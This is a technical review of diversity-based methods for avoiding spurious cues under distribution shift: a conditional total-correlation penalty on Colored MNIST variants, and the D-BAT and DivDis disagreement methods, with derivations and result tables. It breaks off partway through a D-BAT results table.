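Both methods do better when the environments differ more, which Zhou and colleagues take as support for the theory. However, most of the improvement seems to come from a weaker spurious correlation, and little of it from IRM's ability to compare environments. ERM's worst-group accuracy rose by 22 points even though ERM doesn't use the division into environments. With two equally large environments, a difference of 0.8 means that the colour contradicts the label in 40–60% of the pooled images, so colour barely predicts the label. IRM's lead over ERM in the worst group was 7 points with identical environments, where IRM had no differences to use, and 8 points with very different ones.

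## Diversity as conditional independence between representations

The ERM objective does not reward two networks for relying on different cues. Pace and colleagues train several networks at once and penalise the information that their representations share beyond what the label explains. Each network must still classify the source data well, so ideally one learns to detect grass and another learns to detect cows.

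The inspiration was quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computation. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues explain in *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) that traditional optimisation algorithms search for a single best solution. Quality-diversity algorithms collect many good solutions that behave differently. For a walking robot, one might group gaits by how long each foot stays on the ground and keep the fastest gait in each group. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues stress that a niche counts even if it is not a peak in performance, so a slow but unusual gait can stay in the collection.

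Pace and colleagues adopted this goal but pursued it with a different method. Quality-diversity algorithms typically need a behaviour descriptor, a measurement chosen in advance that assigns each solution to a niche. Foot contact is an obvious choice for a robot, but a descriptor for a cow classifier would have to measure something like reliance on grass, and anyone who already suspects that reliance can address it more simply. The MAP-Elites algorithm also relies on random mutations, which limits it to low-dimensional solutions, according to Faldor, Chalumeau and colleagues in *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy*. Even a small image classifier has tens of thousands of weights. Pace and colleagues therefore use gradient descent, with an information-theoretic penalty in place of niches. They suggest learning descriptors from data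 as future work, and *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) cites later papers on discovering behaviours automatically.

### Total correlation

The penalty is based on total correlation, a quantity Watanabe introduced in 1960. For random variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, it is

$$TC(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \mathrm{KL}\Big[\,p(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\prod_i p(x_i)}\right]$$

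KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the variables' joint distribution with the one they would have if they were independent. Total correlation is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and it is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. For two variables, it equals their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

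Two copies of the same fair coin toss have a total correlation of 1 bit, and three copies have 2 bits. Total correlation can also detect dependence among three or more variables when every pair is independent. For example, if a third variable records whether two independent fair coin tosses match, any two of the three variables are independent but together determine the third, and the total correlation is 1 bit.

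Pace and colleagues apply the measure to the representations $h_1(X), \dots, h_n(X)$ that $n$ networks compute from the same image. They use the conditional version, which makes the comparison separately within each class and averages the results:

$$TC(h_1(X),\dots,h_n(X)\mid Y) = \mathbb{E}_Y\Big[\mathrm{KL}\Big[\,p(h_1(X),\dots,h_n(X)\mid Y)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{i=1}^n p(h_i(X)\mid Y)\Big]\Big]$$

### Why the penalty takes the label as given

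If two networks classify every source photograph correctly and the two classes are equally common, the networks' predictions are identical, so their representations share at least 1 bit of information. The representations are therefore not independent, even if the networks use entirely different cues.

Less accurate networks have the same problem to a smaller degree. In Colored MNIST, the noisy label matches the digit 75% of the time and the colour 85% of the time. Digit and colour therefore agree with each other with probability $0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.675$. Independent cues with equally common values would agree half the time. The mutual information is

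$$1 + 0.675\log_2 0.675 + 0.325\log_2 0.325 \approx 0.09 \text{ bits}$$

This dependence disappears once the noisy label is known. The table compares each combination's actual frequency with the frequency expected if the cues were independent.

| Digit | Label the colour indicates | All images | If independent | Images labelled 5–9 | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 5–9 | 33.75% | 25% | 63.75% | 63.75% |
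| 5–9 | 0–4 | 16.25% | 25% | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| 0–4 | 5–9 | 16.25% | 25% | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| 0–4 | 0–4 | 33.75% | 25% | 3.75% | 3.75% |

The last two columns match because the colour depends on the noisy label and a random flip independent of the digit, so the label is the only link between the two cues. Pace and colleagues expect the same of other data if the representations have no common cause besides the label.

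*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) compares the conditional and unconditional penalties on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. A linear model has to recover two attributes from a noisy measurement of each. The attributes' correlation is 0.8 in the training data and 0 in the test data.

| Objective | Variance explained, training | Variance explained, test | Weight on an attribute's own measurement | Weight on the other measurement |
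|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error alone | 91.9% | 87.6% | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Squared error, no mutual information | 69.8% | 65.0% | 1.07 | −0.46 |
| Squared error, no conditional mutual information | 90.9% | 90.9% | 1 | 0 |

The ordinary model uses each measurement to correct for noise in the other, which helps only while the attributes remain correlated. Requiring independent outputs makes the model worse even on the training data, because it has to produce uncorrelated estimates of correlated quantities. The conditional version keeps the two attributes separate and does one percentage point worse in training. This supports the principle more than it supports Pace and colleagues' method, because Funke and colleagues condition on the attributes themselves and so need annotations for both. For the cows, that would mean labeling the background as well as the animal.

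Unlike disagreement, conditional independence is also compatible with accuracy. If two networks must give different answers to a training photograph with two possible labels, one of them has to be wrong. *DICE* (2021), which uses an adversarial estimate of conditional redundancy to improve ensembles, argues that earlier methods of diversifying predictions drastically reduced the accuracy of individual members.

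This explains why two networks with separate cues can satisfy the penalty, but not why training should find such a pair. Pace and colleagues offer an informal argument for the latter, which they call speculative. Suppose one network relies on the background, and the other on the animal plus part of the background. Seeing part of a background presumably reduces uncertainty about the rest of the background more than seeing part of an animal would. The overlapping pair should therefore have a higher total correlation than a pair that uses separate cues. They give no theorem for when this holds.

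### The objective

Pace and colleagues first state the task as a constrained problem: minimise the networks' summed risk while keeping the conditional total correlation below a threshold $\epsilon$. In practice they solve an unconstrained version,

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(c_i(h_i(X)),Y)\big] + \beta\,TC(h_1(X),\dots,h_n(X)\mid Y)$$

where $\theta$ contains the weights of all the networks and their linear heads $c_i$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They use $\beta = 10$ throughout, and estimate the risk from the training examples as usual.

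We can work out what this objective favours on Colored MNIST by assuming that each representation contains only the cues listed below and that each head uses them optimally. All quantities are in bits.

| First network uses | Second network uses | Sum of log losses | Conditional total correlation | Objective at $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Digit | 1.42 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Colour | Nothing | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
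| Colour | Colour and digit | 1.12 | 0.61 | 7.22 |
| Colour | Colour | 1.22 | 0.61 | 7.32 |
| Colour and digit | Colour and digit | 1.02 | 1.42 | 15.23 |

Without the penalty, the last pair is the best, and as the previous section showed, even a classifier that makes ideal use of both cues always predicts the label indicated by the colour. With the penalty, the best pair is the colour detector and the digit detector. This holds for any $\beta$ above about 0.5, so the value of 10 is much larger than necessary.

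The runner-up pairs a colour detector with a network that has learned nothing, and it is only 0.19 bits behind. A useless network shares no information with anything, so it incurs the same penalty as a digit detector. The second network's own classification loss keeps it useful, while the penalty makes the digit detector's lower source accuracy worth accepting.

### Estimating the penalty

The calculation above was possible because each cue has two values, but a learned representation is a vector whose distribution is unknown. Pace and colleagues therefore train another network, the critic, to tell real combinations of representations from shuffled ones.

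In a real combination, all the representations come from the same image. In a shuffled one, each network's representation comes from an image drawn at random from the batch, the group of examples used in one training step. If the representations are independent, shuffling changes nothing and the critic can only guess. The critic $f$ assigns a score to each combination, and the estimate is

$$\widehat{TC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{f(h_1(x_i),\dots,h_n(x_i))}}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{f(h_1(x_{\pi_{1,j}}),\dots,h_n(x_{\pi_{n,j}}))}}$$

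where $K$ is the number of real combinations, $M$ the number of shuffled ones, and $\pi_{k,j}$ the randomly chosen image that supplies network $k$'s part of the $j$-th shuffled combination. For the conditional version, all the images in one such calculation have the same label, and the result is averaged over labels. Shuffling across labels would let the critic spot a fake simply because one part came from a "0–4" image and the other from a "5–9" image.

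On images labelled 5–9, two colour detectors both indicate 5–9 in 85% of real combinations and both indicate 0–4 in the other 15%. In shuffled combinations they differ 25.5% of the time. The best critic scores each combination by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in real data to its frequency in shuffled data. This ratio is $0.85/0.7225 \approx 1.18$ when both indicate 5–9 and $0.15/0.0225 \approx 6.67$ when both indicate 0–4. Averaging the base-2 logarithms over the real combinations gives 0.61 bits, as in the table. For a colour detector and a digit detector, every ratio is 1, so the estimate is zero.

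The formula is modelled on InfoNCE, an estimator of mutual information that had given useful gradients in the team's early experiments with two networks. InfoNCE provably computes a lower bound on mutual information. Funke and colleagues point out that lower bounds make sense for maximising mutual information, but minimising one does not guarantee that the mutual information itself falls, because the bound may only become looser.

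The modified estimator lacks even that guarantee. InfoNCE includes the real pair in its denominator, which keeps the estimate below $\log K$. The denominator above contains only shuffled combinations, apart from chance repeats, so this limit does not apply. Averaging over a finite number of shuffled combinations also biases the estimate upwards, while an imperfect critic biases it downwards. Pace and colleagues call it a proxy. A low value may mean that the networks share little, or that the critic has failed to detect what they share.

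### Alternating between critic and classifiers

With the estimate in place of the exact penalty, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(c_i(h_i(X)),Y)\big] + \beta\,\max_\phi\,\widehat{TC}(h_1(X),\dots,h_n(X)\mid Y)$$

where $\phi$ contains the critic's weights. Training alternates between two steps. The first changes the critic to raise the estimate, with the classifiers fixed. The second changes the classifiers to lower the sum of their losses and the weighted estimate, with the critic fixed. As the critic finds one form of dependence, the classifiers get a gradient that removes it, and the critic has to find another.

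Each classifier had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and a 32-dimensional representation. The critic had two hidden layers of 256 units and took the concatenated representations as input. Batches contained 256 images, with $M = 64$ shuffled combinations, and training lasted 250 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

Adversarial training of this kind is often unstable, and Pace and colleagues report two measures that helped. They used an optimiser without momentum (momentum carries part of each update over into the next), which they describe as apparently crucial. They also rescaled every representation to length 1 before giving it to the critic. The rescaling also stops the classifiers from changing the critic's scores just by making their representations larger or smaller.

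### Three tests on frozen networks

To find out which cues the networks had learned, Pace and colleagues froze them and moved to a target distribution in which only one cue still predicted the label. On Colored MNIST, that cue was the digit, and colour was uninformative. A colour detector should therefore be right 50% of the time, while label noise limits even a perfect digit detector to 75%.

They used labelled target images in three ways:

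- "Best" selects the single network that does best on the target data and keeps its predictions unchanged. It trains no parameters.
- "Ensemble" fits a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) to the networks' predictions, with one parameter per network.
- "Linear" fits a logistic regression to all the representations joined together. This is a linear probe, with 64 weights for two networks and 160 for five.

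"Best" is the most direct test of whether one network has learned to detect the digit. "Linear" can succeed even if no network relies on the digit, as long as the information is somewhere in the representations.

The paper describes the label budget as "500 training and validation observations from the novel test distribution" and reports accuracy on the remaining 9,000 images. Since the standard MNIST test set contains 10,000 images, the budget was probably 500 for training and another 500 for validation.

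### Colored MNIST, with and without a common cause

The first task was Colored MNIST with its two training environments merged, so that the networks could not use the differences between them. IRM, which needs those environments, still received them separately.

The second task, Rotated Colored MNIST, violates the assumption that the label is the cues' only common cause. A new binary variable both rotates the digit and perturbs the colour, so rotation and colour remain related within each class. The same could happen in photographs of cows. Highland cattle often stand on moorland and dairy cows on green pasture, so breed and background would be related even among photographs labelled "cow". A cow detector could still be independent of a grass detector given the label, but only if its representation left out the breed.

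The table shows the average target accuracy over ten runs, in percent. Standard deviations range from 0.4 to 2.9 points, except for the 7.1 points of ERM's linear probe on the rotated data.

| Method | Networks | Colored: linear | Colored: ensemble | Colored: best | Rotated: linear | Rotated: ensemble | Rotated: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional penalty | 2 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
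| Conditional penalty | 3 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 66.8 |
| Conditional penalty | 5 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 61.8 | 61.4 | 56.8 | 57.9 |
| Unconditional penalty | 2 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.6 | 64.0 | 65.5 | 65.3 |
| Unconditional penalty | 3 | 64.3 | 67.3 | 63.8 | 59.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |
| Unconditional penalty | 5 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 58.9 | 60.8 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| IRM | 1 | 69.7 | – | 68.6 | 70.2 | – | 70.3 |
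| ERM | 1 | 56.8 | – | 50.3 | 61.6 | – | 50.4 |

With two networks and the conditional penalty, all three tests on Colored MNIST give 69.8%. The linear probe does not improve on the better network, so that network must already rely on the digit. Adaptation therefore needs very little labelled data, since about 50 labelled images are enough to choose correctly, almost every time, between a network with 70% accuracy and one with 50%.

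ERM's own predictions are at chance, as expected of a network that follows the colour. A linear probe on its representation reaches 56.8%, so the representation contains some usable information about the digit, but much less than the two-network collection does. IRM's results nearly match those of the two networks, though Pace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal because IRM had the environment labels.

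The pair was slightly more accurate on the rotated data than on ordinary Colored MNIST, perhaps because the networks discarded the common information. Pace and colleagues do not claim to have established this, and note only that the method produced accurate predictions in both cases. ERM's linear probe also did better on the rotated data, at 61.6%, but its accuracy varied widely between runs. That accuracy is about the same as the five-network collection's (61.4%) and higher than that of both larger collections trained with the unconditional penalty. The claim that the method beats ERM in every condition therefore holds for ordinary Colored MNIST but not for the rotated version.

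### Conditional versus unconditional

The conditional penalty did better than the unconditional one in every comparison. With two networks, its advantage under the linear probe was 3.1 points on Colored MNIST and 7.3 points on the rotated version. This agrees with the theory, but the theory predicts a much larger difference.

If the penalty is unconditional, the 0.09 bits shared by digit and colour add 0.90 to the objective at $\beta = 10$, while using the digit reduces the second network's classification loss by only 0.19 bits. An exact optimiser would therefore make the second network useless, since this gives a total of 1.61, compared with 2.32 for a colour detector and a digit detector. The best network in the collection would then be at chance on the target data. It actually reached 66.6%, so the trained networks were evidently not at the minimum of the exact objective. The critic may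 have missed much of such a weak dependence, or training may have stopped before the penalty could remove the digit. In either case, the choice of a conditional penalty mattered less in practice than the exact objective implies, and the method's success doesn't directly confirm the information-theoretic argument.

### Three cues and three networks

In the third task, Two-Colored MNIST, each image has a second colour signal, and both this signal and the digit match the noisy label 75% of the time. Pace and colleagues trained three networks and tested them on two target distributions, one where only the digit was informative and one where only the second colour was. They report results only for the best configuration.

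| Method | Digit only: linear | Digit only: ensemble | Digit only: best | Second colour only: linear | Second colour only: ensemble | Second colour only: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional penalty, 3 networks | 65.5 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| IRM | 67.5 | – | 62.8 | 75.1 | – | 56.3 |
| ERM | 54.7 | – | 56.3 | 74.9 | – | 55.8 |

One of the three networks reaches 74.9% when only the second colour is informative, which is almost the highest accuracy possible. Its predictions must match the second colour almost every time, so it would be near chance when only the digit is informative. The 65.4% in that test must therefore come from a different network. Pace and colleagues conclude that the three networks isolated the three cues.

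ERM learned the second colour completely, but its head failed to use it. A linear probe on its representation scores 74.9%, while its own predictions score 55.8%. Low accuracy in the other tables may therefore not mean that a network failed to learn a cue. Once a few hundred target labels were available to train a probe, the diverse collection had no advantage on the second colour, but it led by almost 11 points on the digit, possibly because a colour is much easier to extract from an image than the class of a handwritten digit.

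Training was harder on this task. Pace and colleagues doubled the epochs to 500 and trained the critic for five steps per classifier step, apparently because the penalty's gradients were otherwise of little use. This difficulty is a concern for larger problems, where the number of cues is unknown and may be far greater than three.

### More networks than cues

Accuracy fell as the number of networks grew. The best single network's accuracy dropped from 69.8% in a collection of two to 61.8% in a collection of five on Colored MNIST, and from 71.4% to 57.9% on the rotated data. The digit detectors themselves got worse, and the probe's larger number of weights cannot explain the drop because the "best" test trains no weights.

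Minimising the exact objective should not cause such a decline. If one network has already learned colour and another digit, a third does best by learning nothing. That adds 1 bit of log loss, whereas a second digit detector would add 0.81 bits of log loss plus a penalty of 8.1. The first two networks could stay unchanged. The decline therefore seems to come from the estimate or the optimisation. Pace and colleagues similarly suspect that the critic's task becomes harder with more networks and that the method struggles to manage excess capacity.

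*Learning diverse representations for fast adaptation to distribution shift* treats the number of networks as another setting to tune. But nobody knows how many cues there are in natural photographs, and someone who guesses five when there are two could lose most of the benefit.

### Tuning and baselines

Pace and colleagues used labelled data from the target distribution to train a small classifier at the end and, as a validation set, to tune the hyperparameters. They report test accuracy at the settings with the best validation score. The experiment shows what the method can do when developers already have examples of the shift while they train the networks. If the shift came later, developers would have to choose the number of networks and the length of training without those examples. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs such data, and point out that IRM's original experiments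 did too.

Tuning is unlikely to explain the difference between 50.3% and 69.8% on Colored MNIST, because the best classifier for the source data relies on colour. But changing a single network's objective can also lead it to use the digit, as the results for spectral decoupling showed.

The ERM baseline is also weak because it is a single network with a representation of 32 numbers, compared with 64 for the pair. A fairer comparison would include two ERM networks trained from different seeds, with a probe on both representations. This pair would probably fail the "best" test, because a new seed rarely changes which cue a network uses, but it might narrow the 13-point gap under the linear probe. *Learning a Non-Redundant Collection of Classifiers*, the follow-up to this work, adds further baselines.

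All three tasks are variants of one data set with small images and artificial colours. Pace and colleagues explain that they needed cues they could manipulate and knew of no suitable data set that was more complex and natural. Waterbirds, released the year before, would have been a more demanding test, although its backgrounds are artificial too.

### When cues remain dependent given the label

Whether two cues are independent given the label depends on how the data were generated. In Colored MNIST, the digit influences the noisy label and the colour depends only on that label, so digit and colour are independent given the label. Under other causal structures, two cues can remain dependent given the label.

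Conditioning on the label can make independent cues dependent. For example, doctors might label a skin lesion suspicious if it is dark, irregular or both, where half of all lesions are dark and, independently, half are irregular. Among suspicious lesions, any that is not dark must be irregular, so the two cues are dependent given the label. Their conditional mutual information, averaged over both labels, is 0.19 bits. The penalty would therefore discourage two networks from dividing these cues between them, even though the cues are independent across all lesions.

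For this reason, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, start from the causal graph. They show that enforcing enough of the conditional independencies implied by the graph can identify features that are not spurious. They also distinguish graphs for which ERM across the training domains already finds such features from graphs for which it does not. The method of Pace and colleagues enforces the same independence regardless of the graph, so the user does not need to know the graph, but the result depends on whether the assumption fits it.

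### When the spurious correlation is complete

The penalty is also weakest when a cue predicts the label perfectly, which is when diversity would be most useful. It acts on information that the representations share beyond the label, and such a cue contains none. Two identical colour detectors share 0.61 bits given the label when colour predicts it correctly 85% of the time. This falls to 0.29 bits at 95%, 0.08 at 99% and zero at 100%.

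If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, two networks that both record only "grass" or "sand" have a conditional total correlation of zero and classify every training photograph correctly. They therefore minimise the objective as well as a grass detector paired with a cow detector, for any value of $\beta$.

Real representations usually contain more than one binary cue, so there is usually some dependence for the penalty to reduce. For example, two grass detectors might both record the shade of the grass, and the critic could detect that they vary together among the cows. But one network can remove this dependence by ignoring the shade, without using any features of the animal. Simplicity bias makes this more likely if the animal is harder to recognise. Pace and colleagues did not test a complete correlation, since even the most predictive cue in all their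 tasks was wrong for 15% of the training labels.

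## Diversity as disagreement on unlabelled data

When a spurious correlation is complete, the conditional penalty may not distinguish two grass detectors from a grass detector paired with a cow detector, because it compares networks only on source photographs. Unlabelled photographs from the new setting do distinguish these pairs. Two grass detectors give the same answer for a cow on a beach, while a grass detector and a cow detector give different answers.

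In February 2022, two groups independently turned this observation into a training method. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) introduced D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) in *Agree to Disagree*, and Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced DivDis in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Both methods train a set of predictors to match the labels on the source data while differing from each other on unlabelled target data.

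Infinitely many predictors fit the source data, and most of the differences between them don't matter. Lee and colleagues therefore treat two predictors as the same if they give the same answer for every photograph in the unlabelled set. With two classes and $n$ photographs, this leaves at most $2^n$ distinct predictors. Two grass detectors that differ only in how they handle heavy pixelation count as one unless the unlabelled set contains pixelated photographs. However, no method of this kind can isolate a cue that never conflicts with the others in the unlabelled set.

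### D-BAT's bound on the target error

Pagliardini and colleagues start from the error that an ordinary model $h_1$ will make on the target distribution. Let $L_T(h, h')$ be the expected loss on the target when $h$ makes the predictions and $h'$ supplies the labels, and let $h_T$ be the correct but unknown labelling. $\mathcal{H}_S^*$ is the set of predictors with the lowest possible source risk, and $\mathcal{H}_T^*$ is the corresponding set for the target. The key assumption is that at least one predictor, such as a cow detector, belongs to both. Then

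$$L_T(h_1, h_T) = \max_{h_2 \in \mathcal{H}_S^* \cap \mathcal{H}_T^*} L_T(h_1, h_2) \le \max_{h_2 \in \mathcal{H}_S^*} L_T(h_1, h_2)$$

The equality holds because predictors in $\mathcal{H}_T^*$ give the correct answers on the target, so comparing $h_1$ with any of them is the same as comparing it with the true labels. The inequality holds because the maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. The right-hand side contains no target labels. It is the largest disagreement with $h_1$ on the target among predictors that fit the source data.

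Suppose $h_1$ is a grass detector and 40% of the target photographs show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. Its error is 40%, and a cow detector disagrees with it on exactly those photographs, so the bound is at least 40%. The bound may be much higher, because a flexible network that can distinguish target photographs from source photographs, perhaps by image quality, could fit the source and disagree with $h_1$ on the whole target. The bound would then be an uninformative 100%.

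Older theory on adapting to new domains uses a similar quantity, called discrepancy, but takes the maximum over all predictors. Restricting the maximum to predictors that fit the source makes the bound tighter. The bound concerns the error of $h_1$ and doesn't prove that the predictor that disagrees most with $h_1$ is accurate on the target. Pagliardini and colleagues hope that models spread widely across $\mathcal{H}_S^*$ will include one close to the correct labelling.

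### The agreement loss

To find such a predictor, D-BAT minimises agreement with $h_1$ on unlabelled photographs. For two classes, the loss on a photograph $\tilde{x}$ is

$$A(\tilde{x}) = -\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to "cow". The expression in the large brackets is the probability that two labels differ if one draws each independently from its model's prediction. If $h_1$ gives "cow" a probability of 95%, the values are as follows.

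| Second model's probability of "cow" | Probability that the labels differ | Agreement loss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 2.35 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.10 |

The second model $h_2$ then minimises its ordinary source loss plus this term, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\min_{h_2}\; L_S(h_2) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim T}\,[A(\tilde{x})]$$

With more than two classes, D-BAT takes the class that one of the models predicts and groups all the other classes into one. Each model after the second has to disagree with all the earlier models, and the loss averages over them.

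### Why D-BAT trains one model at a time

The derivation leads to an objective that trains both models at once, but Pagliardini and colleagues found this unstable. Although they don't analyse the cause, the loss suggests one. The derivative of the expression inside the logarithm with respect to $p_2$ is $1 - 2p_1$. If the first model is already trained and assigns "cow" a probability of 95%, the derivative is $-0.9$, which steadily pushes the second model towards "camel". Early in joint training, both probabilities are near 50%, so the derivative is close to zero. Small fluctuations in one model can then reverse the push on the other, so which model gives which answer is largely a matter of chance.

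D-BAT therefore trains $h_1$ by ordinary ERM, freezes it, and then trains $h_2$ to disagree with it. This also preserves the ERM solution. On a two-dimensional toy problem, sequential training produced one model with a simple boundary and one with a more complex boundary, whereas joint training produced two models more complex than the ERM solution. Pagliardini and colleagues want to keep the simplest predictor because nobody knows in advance whether its cue is spurious.

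Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) point out in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that training in sequence works poorly without a strong simplicity bias. If neither cue is much easier to learn than the other, the first model may blend them, and a second model trained to disagree with it then doesn't isolate either cue.

### DivDis and its shared network

DivDis trains all its predictors together. They share one network and differ only in their heads, each of which must classify the source data correctly. For every pair of heads $f_i$ and $f_j$, the training objective adds the mutual information between their predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_j$ on the unlabelled target data:

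$$L_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)\,\big\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\,p(\hat{y}_j)\big]$$

Pace and colleagues needed a critic network because they compared whole representations. DivDis compares predictions, which take only a few values, so it can compute its loss directly. It multiplies the heads' probabilities for each photograph in a batch to get a small table of joint probabilities. It then averages these tables over the batch and compares the result with the product of the heads' average predictions.

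A head that answers "cow" for every target photograph shares no information with any other head, so the mutual-information loss alone would accept it. Lee and colleagues add a term that compares the average prediction of each head with an expected label distribution $p(y)$, usually the one in the source data. The full objective is

$$\sum_i L_S(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} L_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\hat{y}_i)\,\big\|\,p(y)\big]$$

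If half of the target photographs should be cows, the last term penalizes a head that always answers "cow" by 1 bit.

Each training step takes about twice as much compute as a step of ERM, because the network processes a target batch as well as a source batch. Extra heads in DivDis add very little compute, whereas D-BAT trains a complete new network for each predictor, so its total compute grows with the number of predictors. After training, DivDis uses a few target labels to choose a head.

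### A predictor and its exact opposite

Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement because two predictors can disagree on every target photograph and still use the same feature. Reversing any predictor's answers produces such a pair. For example, if one predictor detects grass, a second that always gives the opposite answer also relies on grass.

The next table compares possible partners for a grass detector under both criteria. In the balanced target, cows and camels appear equally often on grass and on sand. The other target contains only cows on sand and camels on grass. The figures cover only the target photographs and exclude the source loss.

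| Partner for the grass detector | Balanced: disagreement | Balanced: mutual information | Conflicts only: disagreement | Conflicts only: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another grass detector | 0% | 1 bit | 0% | 1 bit |
| Its exact opposite | 100% | 1 bit | 100% | 1 bit |
| Cow detector | 50% | 0 | 100% | 1 bit |
| Always "cow" | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

On the balanced target, Lee and colleagues are right to minimise mutual information rather than maximise disagreement. Maximising disagreement favours a second classifier that always predicts the opposite of the first. Mutual information is as high for that classifier as for a copy of the first, but it is zero, the best possible score, for the cow detector. A classifier that gives every image the same label would also score zero, but the term penalising one-class predictions rules it out.

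The argument reverses when the target contains only examples where the two cues conflict. A cow detector and a grass detector always give opposite answers there, so the correct partner gets the worst possible mutual information score. Pagliardini and colleagues demonstrate this problem with points in a plane. They fixed a horizontal boundary as the first classifier and compared possible partners that all fitted the source data perfectly. Maximising disagreement selected the correct vertical boundary, while minimising mutual information selected a diagonal one. They conclude that mutual information is theoretically the wrong measure, but their unlabelled points came only from the regions where the cues conflict. Lee and colleagues' similar task uses a target covering all four quadrants, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

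Pagliardini and colleagues prove a theorem about D-BAT that assumes two binary cues always agree in the source data and always conflict in the unlabelled data. Under this assumption, if the first model follows one cue, the best second model follows the other. On a balanced target, the agreement loss also favours different answers for cows on grass, even though the source labels require the same answer. If the weight $\alpha$ on this loss is small, the second model can still fit the source labels. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), Benoit, Jiang and colleagues find that a large $\alpha$ makes the second model the exact opposite of the first. Each criterion therefore suits a different mix rate, the share of unlabelled examples on which the competing cues imply different labels.

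### What independent predictions can still miss

Independence rules out the exact opposite, but it doesn't guarantee that a head has learned anything useful. For example, a head could detect grass in source photographs but, on photographs taken with the new camera, answer "cow" whenever the picture is bright. If brightness is unrelated to both grass and animal, this head fits every source label, predicts both classes equally often and is independent of the grass detector. It therefore satisfies the whole DivDis objective but is right only half the time on the target.

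D-BAT has the same problem. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when telling the source data from the unlabelled data is easier than learning another cue. They found that large networks can exploit this difference more readily and so need a smaller $\alpha$, with values ranging from 1 down to one millionth. Daniels and colleagues report the same limitation for their newer method, ACE, whose predictors may also disagree based on unrelated features.

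Benoit and colleagues show that diversity alone does not guarantee an accurate predictor. For a target set of 1,024 images and two classes, their result gives 2,047 labellings. No two of these agree on more than half of the images, and none is correct on more than half. A sufficiently flexible network could produce any of them while fitting the source data. When these methods work, it is because training favours some of the possible predictors over others, as it does in ERM.

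### Two dimensions and pairs of images

The experiments therefore have to test whether the learned predictors correspond to recognisable cues. Lee and colleagues began with points in a square. Labelled points from one class fill the upper left quadrant and those from the other fill the lower right, so either coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly. The unlabelled points fill all four quadrants, and the correct boundary for the target data is vertical.

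ERM blends the two coordinates and draws a diagonal boundary, which would classify 75% of the target data correctly. The two DivDis heads started with similar boundaries. Once they fitted the source data, their mutual information fell and they separated, one towards the vertical boundary and the other towards the horizontal one. The same happened when added noise made the correct cue harder to learn. With 20 linear heads, the boundaries covered the whole range consistent with the labels. In a three-dimensional version, independently trained models each used a roughly equal mix of the inputs, while the DivDis heads came much closer to using one input each.

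MNIST-CIFAR is a harder test because its digits are much simpler than its photographs. DivDis was trained on the completely correlated pairs and on unlabelled pairs in which digit and photograph were unrelated. It predicted the photograph's label with over 75% accuracy, while ERM, JTT and group DRO stayed at chance (50%). A visualisation showed that one head responded to the digit and the other to the photograph. DivDis's accuracy was still well below the 95.4% that Shah and colleagues obtained with a network trained on photographs alone, although the networks may not be comparable.

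Finding more than two cues proved difficult. Lee and colleagues also trained four heads on collages of four small images, in which each image predicted the label. The best head for each cue, with their upper limit for that cue in parentheses, reached an accuracy of 99.4% on handwritten digits (99.7%), 75.1% on house numbers (89.7%), 66.1% on clothing (77.4%) and 53.4% on photographs (68.7%). Accuracy on photographs, the hardest cue, was close to chance.

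### D-BAT on six data sets

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with two models on three data sets with complete spurious correlations and three that are more natural. Their Colored MNIST has ten digit classes, each with its own colour and no label noise. They also paired digits with images of coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST, and built their own version of MNIST-CIFAR. Office-Home, one of the more natural sets, contains pictures of 65 kinds of household object in several styles.

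The table gives the average test accuracy of whichever of the two models did better on labelled validation data. In the three artificial data sets, the spurious cue was random in the validation images, so choosing the model this way used information about the shift.

| Data set | ERM | D-BAT with unlabelled target images | D-BAT with other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ten classes | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
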